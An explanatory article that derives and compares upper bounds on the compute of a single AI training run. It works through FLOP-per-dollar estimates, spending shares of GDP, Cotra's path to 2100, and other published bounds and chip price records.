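# Upper bounds on the compute of a single AI training run, and the FLOP-per-dollar estimates behind them

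## The quantity being bounded and how a bound is computed

Machine-learning models such as the ones behind ChatGPT acquire their abilities through training, a long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. A language model predicts the next word of a text. Over the past decade, researchers have found that more computation and more data regularly gave more capable systems, a pattern the industry calls a scaling law (Bhatia, 2026, *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*). People who forecast what AI will be able to do in ten or thirty years therefore often start from a compute bound, which is an upper limit on how much computation anyone could put into a single model by then.

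Most compute bounds multiply the most money that could go into training one model by the amount of computation a dollar buys. Both numbers are hard to estimate. The second also depends on a few implicit accounting choices, which can lead two people who agree on all the facts to bounds that differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Units, and what counts as one run

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or of a cluster of chips working together. Writers use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either, so readers need to check which one a source means. Older papers also use the petaflop/s-day, which is an amount despite its name. It equals 1e15 operations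 per second for one day, or 8.64e19 FLOP. The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. Each extra zero is one order of magnitude, a factor of ten.

A FLOP total depends on the counting convention. Many chips multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the model database of the research institute Epoch AI, counts that step as two FLOP, to match the way chip makers report speed. According to the series *Transformative AI and Compute*, some people count it as one, which halves their totals.

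A training run is the single continuous computation that produces one model. It includes the fine-tuning that follows the main phase of training, but excludes earlier experiments and all later use of the model. A bound on one run therefore doesn't limit a developer's total spending on computing. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less computation in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5. But in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI says GPT-5 probably took more when experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

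### The largest runs so far

By Bhatia's figures, training OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, took about 1.8e19 FLOP, and training GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1e25. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, now has the highest estimate of any model, at about 9.4e26 FLOP according to Our World in Data. That is some fifty million times the figure for GPT-1, eight years earlier. The previous record holder was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI had listed at about 5e26. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that an ordinary laptop would need about 30 million years to perform 1e27 FLOP.

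These are outsiders' estimates, since the big developers seldom publish the details. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote in a post that OpenAI had trained Astra on roughly 100,000 or more of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (quoted in 今泉, 2026, *AGI一歩手前のAstraは1,400本のラックスケールシステムGB200 NVL72でトレーニング*). Each chip has a top speed of about 2.5e15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the cluster averaged 40% of that speed for 100 days, it performed about 8.6e26 operations, which is close to the published estimate. But the 40% and the 100 days are guesses, and other plausible guesses would double or halve the result.

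Entries in the database have confidence grades for this reason. According to Our World in Data, the 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way where a developer has disclosed specific technical details, a factor of 10 where the inputs come from a leak or a vague but trustworthy source, and a factor of 31 for best guesses. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, and Our World in Data notes that many of these are among the newest leading models, so a larger run than Astra's may well exist.

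Outsiders can also guess too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to do this with the company's models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 1e26 FLOP, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The largest Claude models may be exceptions, but the statement shows that a model can be at the frontier with a tenth of the record amount of compute.

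### The formula

Written out, the calculation is:

**bound in year Y (FLOP) = spending share × GDP in Y (dollars) × FLOP per dollar in Y**

GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and the spending share is the largest fraction of GDP that would go to one run. Because the terms are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any one of them changes the bound tenfold.

The same multiplication roughly reproduces recent growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts annual growth at 3.5 times for training cost and 1.49 times for chip performance per dollar. Their product is 5.2, and measured training compute has grown about 5 times a year. The match is partly luck, since the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. But the figures do show that most of the growth has come from bigger budgets. Budgets are the only source of growth with a ceiling,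 because the spending share cannot exceed 1. Once that share stops rising, the bound can grow only as fast as the product of economic output and FLOP per dollar.

The share of GDP to use depends on the purpose of the bound. A share of 1 applied to world GDP gives a limit on what is possible, but nobody will spend close to that much because people also need to buy necessities such as food. A tighter limit requires a judgement about how much a company or government would choose to spend, and a common convention is 1% of the GDP of one large country. A war or a panic could invalidate that judgement even if technology didn't change.

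Both limits are upper bounds, so they are wrong only if someone exceeds them, whereas a forecast of run size can be too high or too low. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) invites forecasts on whether anyone will complete a run of 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a new run of that size in pretraining, the main phase of training, until 2027. Astra's estimated total is so close to 1e27 that, given the error ranges, outsiders cannot tell whether it is above or below that figure. This uncertainty matters a good deal to a forecaster but makes no difference to a bound of 1e29 or 1e30.

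### From a data sheet to FLOP per dollar

FLOP per dollar takes some work to calculate, unlike GDP figures, which are easy to look up. A convenient example is the H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI computing from 2023 and is still the industry's standard for comparison.

1. **Peak speed.** Nvidia's data sheet gives about 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The sheet prints a number twice as high, but that one assumes the chip can skip half of the values as zeros, which training runs rarely exploit.
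2. **Utilisation.** No chip runs at its peak for long. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a training run achieves, and 40% is a reasonable figure. That leaves 4e14 FLOP/s.
3. **Working life.** Four years contain about 1.26e8 seconds. A chip that works throughout performs about 5e22 FLOP before its owner retires it.
4. **Price.** An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That buys the bare card. Doubling it to $52,000 makes a rough allowance for the server around it, the network and the power.
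5. **Division.** 5e22 FLOP for $52,000 comes to 9.7e17, or roughly 1e18 FLOP per dollar.

Writers on hardware often report only price-performance, which is peak speed divided by purchase price. Hardware that peaks at 1e15 FLOP/s and costs $26,000, for example, has a price-performance of 3.8e10 FLOP/s per dollar. Under the assumptions above, multiplying price-performance by about 25 million gives FLOP per dollar.

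*Transformative AI and Compute* explains that utilisation falls short of 100% mainly because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and this waiting tends to get worse as clusters grow. Transformer cites leaked data that GPT-4 was trained for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 A100s, the chip before the H100. At the A100's peak of 3.1e14 FLOP/s, those chips could have performed about 6.4e25 operations in 95 days. The estimate for the run is 2.1e25, so utilisation was about a third. The assumed 40% is therefore a little high, which is acceptable for an upper bound because it errs towards overestimating compute.

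Doubling the $26,000 chip price to get $52,000 is cruder. Epoch AI lists an Amazon data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion in capital costs for the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. This supports only the rough size of the $52,000 estimate, because it covers construction and equipment but not electricity, and Amazon gets chips of its own design for close to production cost, while the $26,000 includes Nvidia's large margin. The least realistic assumption is probably the four years of uninterrupted work, since real chips break down and stand idle between jobs.

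### Charging the hardware to one run

The figure of 1e18 FLOP per dollar uses the amortised cost, which spreads the price of the hardware over its whole life. A run that occupies a chip for 100 days out of four years is charged for only those 100 days. The upfront cost instead charges the run for the whole cluster, whatever the owner does with it afterwards. In 100 days, or 8.64e6 seconds, the same H100 performs about 3.5e21 FLOP. Dividing that by the same $52,000 gives 6.6e16 FLOP per dollar, about 15 times lower than the amortised figure.

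Published figures for the cost of computation often differ only because some use the amortised cost of the chips and others use the upfront cost, and authors do not always say which they have used. Both methods are legitimate. A company that rents its chips, or has other work for them after the run, pays roughly the amortised cost, while a developer that has to raise the money before the chips arrive faces the upfront cost.

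The amortised figure is harder to apply to very large runs, because it assumes that others will pay to use the chips for the rest of their working lives. Suppose someone spends $300 billion at 1e18 FLOP per dollar and wants the model in 100 days. The run would need about 85 million H100s, which would cost about $4.4 trillion to buy and install. The $300 billion covers only the 100 days, so other customers would have to pay for the rest of the chips' four-year lives. Without those customers, $300 billion buys about 5.8 million chips, which would have to run for the full four years to deliver the same total compute.

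### The choice of number format

A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits (binary digits). Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. The H100's peak is about 7e13 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 1e15 in 16-bit and about 2e15 in 8-bit. Newer chips add a 4-bit format that is faster still. An analyst who uses the H100's 32-bit peak therefore gets a FLOP per dollar about 15 times lower than one who uses its 16-bit peak, at the same price.

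The speedup from using a lower-precision format also varies by chip. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), says that 8-bit arithmetic is usually twice as fast as 16-bit, but 4.4 times as fast on Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3e26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, the work of some 50,000 H100s. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov considered a quarter of that total, and now thinks that Anthropic trained in 16-bit. The hardware estimate only halved, to about 25,000 H100s, because each 16-bit operation takes twice as long. Two runs with the same number of FLOP can therefore differ in cost by a factor of two if they use different formats.

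Our World in Data counts every FLOP in the model database equally, whatever its number format. Epoch AI does adjust for format when it compares chip prices, by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. On that measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. The figure of 1e18 is therefore somewhat low for a buyer of newer chips, though a chip that is faster only in 4-bit arithmetic also scores well on this measure without speeding up a 16-bit run.

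### A present-day example

US GDP is a little over $30 trillion a year and world GDP roughly $120 trillion. With the H100 figures, the formula gives:

| Money spent on one run | Amortised cost (1e18 FLOP per dollar) | Upfront cost, 100-day run (6.6e16 FLOP per dollar) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of US GDP, about $300 billion | 3e29 FLOP | 2e28 FLOP |
| One year of world GDP, about $120 trillion | 1.2e32 FLOP | 8e30 FLOP |

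The smallest of these bounds is about 20 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, and the largest is about 130,000 times. Raising the budget from 1% of US GDP to gross world product adds 2.6 orders of magnitude. Switching between the two ways of charging for the hardware changes the bound by 1.2 orders of magnitude, nearly half as much, for the same budget and chips.

The top row is large but not far beyond what the industry already does. Its $300 billion would buy 5.8 million H100s, almost four times the capacity of the largest known AI data centre, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. About half of the money, $150 billion, would go on the chips themselves. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion of AI chip purchases worldwide in 2025. The bottom row would take $60 trillion of chips, about 300 times that year's sales. The formula uses the same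 price of $26,000 for every chip, although the factories needed to make that many don't exist.

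## Published back-of-envelope bounds

The budgets of $300 billion and $120 trillion give bounds for the present. A bound for 2050 or 2100 also requires estimates of how fast each term of the formula will grow and where that growth will stop. Only a few people have published a full set of these numbers, and several of them took inputs from the same draft report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at the foundation Open Philanthropy.

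### Cotra's path to 2100

Cotra wanted to know when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most of the report estimates how much compute such a model would need, using comparisons with biology. The part on affordability is much shorter. It starts in 2025 because Cotra expected a rapid scale-up before then and slower growth afterwards, as Epoch AI explains in a summary of the report. The inputs, in 2020 dollars, are:

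- A dollar buys 4e17 FLOP in 2025. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until a dollar buys 1e24 FLOP.
- The largest run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, the United States.
- US GDP grows by 3% a year.

We also need a starting value for GDP. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) puts 1% of US GDP in 2021 at $233 billion. At 3% annual growth, that becomes about $262 billion in 2025 and $2.4 trillion in 2100.

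| Year | Money for the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4e17 | 4e26 FLOP |
| 2027 | $2 billion | 7e17 | 1.4e27 FLOP |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6e19 | 5e30 FLOP |
| 2050 | $550 billion | 4e20 | 2e32 FLOP |
| 2070 | $990 billion | 1e23 | 1e35 FLOP |
| 2078 | $1.3 trillion | 1e24 | 1.3e36 FLOP |
| 2100 | $2.4 trillion | 1e24 | 2.4e36 FLOP |

The spending cap takes effect first, in about 2043, when the largest run costs about $440 billion. Until then, rising budgets and falling prices together double the available compute about every 13 months. After 2043, budgets can grow only as fast as GDP, and compute grows by about 36% a year. FLOP per dollar reaches its ceiling in about 2078, after 21 doublings, and compute then grows at 3% a year, the same rate as the economy. Between 2025 and 2100, available compute rises by almost ten orders of magnitude,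 of which cheaper computation accounts for 6.4 and bigger budgets for 3.4.

These dates assume that each trend continues at its full rate until it reaches its limit. Cotra's original model used curves that flatten gradually, so it gives somewhat less compute in the years around those dates. The simpler version errs on the high side, which is appropriate for an upper bound.

Before 2043, though, the path is a forecast of how much developers will choose to spend, not an upper bound. Spending the full 1% of US GDP on a run in 2025 would have bought about 1e29 FLOP at Cotra's price, some 260 times the figure in the table.

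### How Cotra arrived at 1% of GDP

The cap is based on two American megaprojects, described in a passage of Cotra's report that Hadshar quotes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, for an average of about 0.3% a year. The Apollo programme cost about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years, or about 0.9% a year.

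Cotra thought transformative AI would be worth more than either, economically and strategically, and so allowed a project 1% of GDP a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. The money has to cover salaries, data and smaller experiments as well as the final run. Cotra assumed the whole project would cost five times as much as the final run, which leaves 1% of a year's GDP for the run.

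The factor of five is a guess. At the time of the report, Cotra thought a whole project cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final run, and expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 as runs grew more expensive. A ratio of 2 would raise the cap to 2.5% of GDP, and a ratio of 10 would lower it to 0.5%.

One reader of the draft objected to using US GDP, because the developer might be a multinational company whose resources grow with the world economy, which is about four times as large as the US economy. Cotra had considered using a share of world output, but found that this called for a smaller percentage, because coordination is weaker across the world than within a country. National GDP also had more precedents to compare with. Neither this choice nor the ratio of project cost to run cost changes the bound by as much as a factor of ten.

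The two-year doubling time, by contrast, is based on company finances. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. Cotra guessed that a large technology company could also borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. On that basis, an AI company might spend hundreds of billions on a project by 2040, including about $100 billion on the final run. Growth from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two. Hadshar lists 2.5 years for the doubling time. At that slower rate, spending would not reach its cap until about 2047, but the bound for 2100 would be unchanged.

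Lennart Heim adopts the 1% cap in *Transformative AI and Compute* and points out that growth in compute could continue after budgets stop rising if it has come mainly from better hardware, but would mostly end at the cap if it has come mainly from spending. Heim wrote in 2021 that nobody knew how much each had contributed. Epoch AI's more recent growth rates suggest that spending has contributed more. If training costs grow 3.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to 1% of US GDP in under five years, compared with almost eighteen on Cotra's path.

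### The starting price and the ceiling

Cotra's starting price comes from the cloud rental market. In 2020 an hour on a V100, the Nvidia chip two generations before the H100, cost about $1. The V100 peaks at about 1.25e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At a utilisation of one third, $1 buys about 1.5e17 FLOP, which rounds to 1e17. Two doublings by 2025 give 4e17 FLOP per dollar. Rent covers only the hours a customer uses, so this is a form of amortised cost.

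In 2022 Cotra made three corrections, which Hadshar quotes. The A100, the V100's successor, delivered two to three times as many FLOP per dollar. Big companies paid a half to a third of the public rental price. Utilisation had risen from a third to about a half. Together these corrections multiply FLOP per dollar by between 6 and 14, and the revised figure for 2025 was 3.8e18. The H100 calculation, at 1e18, falls between the original and revised estimates.

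An error of this size matters a lot for the 2030 bound but very little for the 2100 bound. If the ceiling stays at 1e24, the revised path reaches it in about 2070 instead of 2078, so the final bound is the same.

The ceiling therefore does most to fix the bound for 2100. Without it, thirty doublings from 2025 would take FLOP per dollar to 4e26 and the bound to about 1e39, more than 400 times higher. Its basis is thin. In the report's appendix, Cotra listed improvements that might arrive over roughly the next 20 years, and *Transformative AI and Compute* sets out the factors:

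| Improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning, with less precise arithmetic and cheaper data movement | 6 |
| Chip makers spread research costs over more years as designs change less often | 2 |
| Sale prices fall for the same reason | 2 |
| Economies of scale and further specialisation | 2 |
| **Product** | **144** |

The first two rows list improvements to the chips, and the other three list reductions in their price. Heim points out that, because of this division, prices could keep falling for a while even if chip design stopped improving. A 144-fold gain from 1e17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 gives about 1.4e19 by 2040, roughly half of Cotra's projection for that year.

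Reaching 1e24 takes another factor of about 70,000, and there is no such list for it. Cotra pointed to unknown future improvements in silicon chips and to other kinds of hardware, such as optical computing, which calculates with light. The estimate of the overall gain is based on past progress. According to Heim, the six orders of magnitude that Cotra allowed up to 2100 are half the number achieved over the previous 60 years.

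The figure of 2e36 FLOP combines a fairly well-motivated budget with a price ceiling that Cotra expected to revise. In the report, she called her price estimates "unusually unstable" and added that a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change them. She described the forecast as most solid up to about 2040 and much less certain afterwards. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the draft, she also warned that many inputs weren't "pinned down well".

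### Dewey's range

Dewey (2021), in *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, uses only round powers of ten. A Fermi estimate is a quick calculation meant to get the order of magnitude right. Dewey looks 20 to 50 years ahead and doesn't tie the results to particular dates.

The lower budget is $1 billion, about the cost of one of the cheapest Mars landers or a year of running the Large Hadron Collider. Dewey thought that AI might reach this level just by becoming a field with expensive experiments, as physics did. The upper budget is $100 billion, for a world in which AI becomes central to competition between countries. Scaled to the US economy of 2020, the Manhattan and Apollo projects would cost about $60 billion and $140 billion a year, and Dewey supposed that a similar programme would spend $10 billion to $100 billion on each of a few large runs every year.

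Dewey started from Cotra's estimate of 1e17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. FLOP per dollar had risen tenfold every five to ten years between about 1970 and 2010. Dewey expected general-purpose computing to improve more slowly from then on, because engineers had already made the easier gains, but thought demand for AI might lead to investment in specialised chips and larger-scale production. The resulting range is 1e19 to 1e23 FLOP per dollar.

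Multiplying the low estimates of spending and FLOP per dollar gives 1e28 FLOP, and multiplying the high estimates gives 1e34 FLOP. FLOP per dollar accounts for four of the six orders of magnitude between these bounds, and spending accounts for the other two.

Dewey's highest price estimate almost exactly matches what Cotra's halving time gives after 50 years. Yet Cotra's path reaches 1e35 FLOP in 2070, ten times Dewey's top figure, because it assumes a larger budget. Dewey's largest budget, $100 billion, was less than half of 1% of US GDP in 2021, which accounts for a factor of about 2.3. Economic growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 4, because Cotra's cap rises with GDP to about $1 trillion by 2070 while Dewey's largest budget stays the same. Dewey expected budgets to rise with GDP but left this out for simplicity.

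Dewey also says that the high end "doesn't look like a solid upper bound", because FLOP per dollar could rise faster than it assumes. Governments and large companies might treat AI hardware as a strategic interest and invest far more in it than they ever have in computing. That could bring breakthroughs that move chips much closer to the physical limits of computation. Dewey saw no quick way to model this and added a caveat instead of a third, higher tier. The 1e34 figure is best read as a high estimate that assumes hardware keeps improving at about its historical pace.

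### Other calculations that run to the end of the century

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a 2023 reworking of Cotra's argument, shows how much depends on the price trend. It uses the same maximum budgets as Dewey, $1 billion and $100 billion, and the same 1e17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. It then tries four futures for the price:

- The current trend lasts all century. FLOP per dollar rises 1.35 times a year and reaches about 3e27 in 2100, so $100 billion buys about 3e38 FLOP.
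- Progress fades very slowly, and FLOP per dollar gains about six orders of magnitude by 2100. The same money buys roughly 1e34 FLOP.
- Progress fades faster, and by 2050 the yearly gain is only 5% of today's.
- Progress fades to that level by 2030, and the economy doesn't grow. The total gain since 2020 is then only about 2.5 times, so $1 billion never buys more than about 2.5e26 FLOP.

The highest and lowest of these totals differ by twelve orders of magnitude, ten of which come from differences in the price of compute. The lowest is already out of date, because the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra is about four times as large.

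The rate of 1.35 combines a yearly hardware gain of 1.32 with 3% economic growth, on the reasoning that a fixed share of GDP buys more each year. Cotra counts that growth as a bigger budget. Over 80 years it multiplies the result by about ten, so combining the FLOP per dollar from this calculation with Cotra's budget would count it twice. The post also describes its second scenario as a rough match for Cotra's guess of six orders of magnitude, but the two have different endpoints. Cotra's guess starts from 4e17 in 2025 and is 6.4 orders before rounding. Six orders from 1e17 in 2020 lead to 1e23, which is a tenth of Cotra's ceiling.

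Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, also from 2023, uses ranges instead of single values and runs the calculation many times. It puts the spending limit for one run between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, a range meant to contain the true limit with 80% probability. If world output grows at the model's central rate of 1.9% a year from $117 trillion in 2023, those limits are about $70 billion and $7 trillion in 2100. Cotra's $2.4 trillion lies well inside the range. The range spans about two orders of magnitude, which reflects how little is known about the spending share.

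This model starts from 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2023 and limits the gains from specialised chips to a factor of 250, on top of general hardware progress. It also assumes that owners keep chips longer when that progress slows. They replace chips after three years when chips improve by 30% a year, but would keep them for twelve if improvement stopped. That change alone would raise FLOP per dollar fourfold, because the same purchase price would cover four times as many hours of use. The other calculations omit this effect. The model's published results are probabilities that transformative AI arrives by a given date, so there is no single compute total to compare with Cotra's.

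Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, gave much lower inputs. Eighty of them took part in a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and about 30 answered the questions on computing. Hadshar converts their median answers into Cotra's terms. They expected the largest run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, with that cost doubling every 8.4 years afterwards, and a dollar to buy 7e17 FLOP, with that amount doubling every 4.1 years.

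Multiplying these answers out to 2050 gives a run that costs about $300 million and uses 1.7e28 FLOP, about 13,000 times less compute than on Cotra's path. Nearly all of the gap comes from differences in spending. Many of the forecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs, whereas Cotra worked backwards from what companies and governments could afford. The forecasters' approach can produce a forecast but not an upper bound, because it leaves out the possibility that someone decides to spend far more.

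### A US national project by 2027

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, study that possibility over a short period. Both wrote for Epoch AI. They suppose that the US government pools the country's private AI computing and spends on the scale of Apollo, and they ask how large a run it could complete by the end of 2027. They don't predict that this will happen. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.8% of US GDP, or $244 billion a year in today's economy, against 0.4% for the Manhattan Project. They take the higher figure and apply it for three years:

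1. Of each year's $244 billion, 80% pays for hardware.
2. A dollar buys 2.2e10 FLOP/s of peak 16-bit speed in the first year, and 30% more in each year after that. Three years of purchases add up to about 1.7e22 FLOP/s.
3. Training in 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed, and a utilisation of 40% leaves about 1.4e22 FLOP/s.
4. Over 100 days, the cluster performs 1.2e29 FLOP.

As a check, Berg and Ho also project Nvidia's sales. They value the AI training hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and expect about $230 billion more each year. They estimate that the total would equal 27 million H100s, which could perform about 3e29 FLOP in 100 days. That looks a little high, since with the 40% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic of the first calculation, 27 million H100s would perform about 1.9e29 FLOP in that time. The lower figure is close to their headline figure of 2e29 FLOP, which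 is about 200 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

Berg and Ho then ask whether the country could power such a cluster, and conclude that power would not lower the 2e29 figure. They estimate that the cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, and note that power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. Their estimate assumes that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. It also counts only 40% of the chips' full power, to match the assumed utilisation, although chips still draw substantial power while waiting for data. If they drew full power throughout, the cluster would need about 18 gigawatts, roughly twice the planned gas capacity. The conclusion that power wouldn't limit the project is therefore less secure than the estimate of how many chips the money would buy.

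Berg and Ho name other obstacles too. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, a surge in demand could raise their price, and developers usually need time for intermediate experiments before they scale up a thousandfold.

Cotra projects that the largest run in 2027 will cost $2 billion, which gives only 1.4e27 FLOP. If spending rose immediately to Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP, or $278 billion, it would buy 1.9e29 FLOP at 7e17 FLOP per dollar, almost the same as the headline figure for the national project. The agreement is partly a coincidence. Three years of Apollo-scale spending come to $732 billion, 2.6 times Cotra's cap, but Berg and Ho charge the full price of the hardware to a single 100-day run, so each dollar buys about a quarter as many operations as at Cotra's rental-based price. If other users paid for the rest of the hardware's four-year working life, the same $732 billion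 would buy about 15 times as much, or 1.7e30 FLOP.

### The published figures compared

The last column of the table splits the gap between each calculation and Cotra's path for the same year into three parts: money, price and accounting. Money is the run's budget. Price is the author's view of how cheap hardware is or will become. Accounting covers choices about how to count the same purchase, such as upfront or amortised cost, the number format and the starting year. Dewey gives no dates, so the table uses 2040 for the low end and 2070 for the high end.

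| Calculation | Year | Money for one run | FLOP per dollar | Result | Gap from Cotra's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, Apollo-scale spending | 2027 | $732 billion | 1.6e17 | 1.2e29 FLOP | Money: 370 times higher. Price: nearly 2 times higher. Accounting: about 7 times lower (upfront cost, partly offset by 8-bit arithmetic). |
| Dewey, low end | 2040 | $1 billion | 1e19 | 1e28 FLOP | Money: 180 times lower. Price: 2.6 times lower. |
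| Superforecasters' medians, from Hadshar | 2050 | $300 million | 6e19 | 1.7e28 FLOP | Money: 1,800 times lower. Price: 7 times lower. |
| Dewey, high end | 2070 | $100 billion | 1e23 | 1e34 FLOP | Money: 10 times lower. |
| *Simplified bio-anchors*, slowly fading progress | 2100 | $100 billion | 1e23 | 1e34 FLOP | Money: 24 times lower. Accounting: 10 times lower (gains counted from 2020). |
| *Simplified bio-anchors*, current trend continues | 2100 | $100 billion | 3e27 | 3e38 FLOP | Money: 24 times lower. Price: 250 times higher (no ceiling). Accounting: 10 times higher (economic growth counted in the price). |
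| Cotra | 2100 | $2.4 trillion | 1e24 | 2.4e36 FLOP | None |

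## What records of chip prices show about FLOP per dollar

On Cotra's path, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 32% a year. Several groups have measured its past growth, and their results range from about 15% to about 80% a year, depending on the period and the method. A tenfold gain takes 16 years at 15% and four years at 80%.

Nearly all of these records track price-performance, which grows at the same rate as FLOP per dollar only if the chips' utilisation and working life stay constant.

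### Computers since 1940

The economist William Nordhaus published one of the longest records in 2001, and *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015) compares it with three others. Nordhaus converted each machine's speed into standard operations per second, a weighted mix of additions and multiplications, and adjusted prices for inflation. From 1940 on, the speed a dollar bought grew by an average of 55% a year, or about tenfold every five years. Growth was below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year after 1980.

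Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended a similar record to 2014 and found a gain of 14.2 orders of magnitude in 74 years, or 56% a year. Both records rely heavily on data that the roboticist Hans Moravec collected, which makes the second weaker confirmation of the first.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used a separate dataset to measure speed per dollar in two ways. Instructions per second per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years. Floating-point operations per second per dollar, measured with a standard test program, rose tenfold only every 7.7 years, or 35% a year. Training consists mostly of floating-point operations, so the slower rate is the relevant one for a compute bound.

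AI Impacts also looked at the cheapest hardware on sale between about 2011 and 2017 and found much slower progress, a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year. Progress was much faster in the 1990s than in either the 1970s or the 2010s, so extrapolating from one of these decades to the next would have produced forecasts that were far off.

### Graphics chips since 2006

Developers train most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built for video games. In 2022 Epoch AI merged two datasets into a list of 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each chip's peak 32-bit speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend. This ratio doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. It therefore grew 33% a year, almost exactly Cotra's rate.

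Price-performance doubled every 2.07 years among the 26 of these GPUs that Epoch AI could match to well-known machine-learning papers. But the sample is small, and the difference from the full list is not statistically significant. Researchers may also have moved to better chips as their budgets grew, which would make the trend look faster than the underlying progress. Among the GPUs that offered the best value in each month, price-performance doubled every 2.95 years. Epoch AI concluded that 2.5 years was the most reliable figure.

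The list gives every model the same weight, however many units it sold. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) object to this in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* and study only the product line that does most AI work. Their sample is 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Peak speed rose 62% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 51% in 32-bit. Launch prices, where the researchers could find them, rose 14.8% a year. Speed per dollar therefore rose more slowly, by 40.8% a year in 16-bit and 31.3% in 32-bit.

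Launch prices rose fastest for the most powerful GPU of each year, at 22.7% a year. For a buyer who always chose that GPU, speed per dollar grew two or three percentage points less per year than the average across the whole line.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also measured memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Bandwidth per dollar grew by only about 8% a year, much more slowly than peak FLOP per dollar. If this makes chips spend more time waiting for data, utilisation falls, and achieved FLOP per dollar grows more slowly than in any of the price-performance series.

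### What buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

A record of chip models doesn't show what people bought. Epoch AI now publishes a series that does. It combines quarterly sales estimates for 24 AI chips with estimates of the prices that buyers paid, and calculates:

**performance per dollar = total speed of all chips sold in the quarter ÷ total money spent on them**

Each chip counts in proportion to the money spent on it, so a bargain that few people can buy barely moves the average.

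Speed here is measured in bit-operations per second, a unit Epoch AI uses to adjust for number format. An H100 performs 1e15 16-bit operations per second, or 1.6e16 bit-operations per second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, that is about 6.1e11 bit-operations per second per dollar.

The figures for the last quarter of 2025 show how the weighting works. The GB200 and GB300 belong to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. Trainium2 is an Amazon chip, and the TPU v6e is one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

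| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $0.6 billion |
| GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5 billion |
| GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 billion |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |
| All others | 2.42 | $9.0 billion |
| **Average dollar** | **2.3** | **$60.1 billion** |

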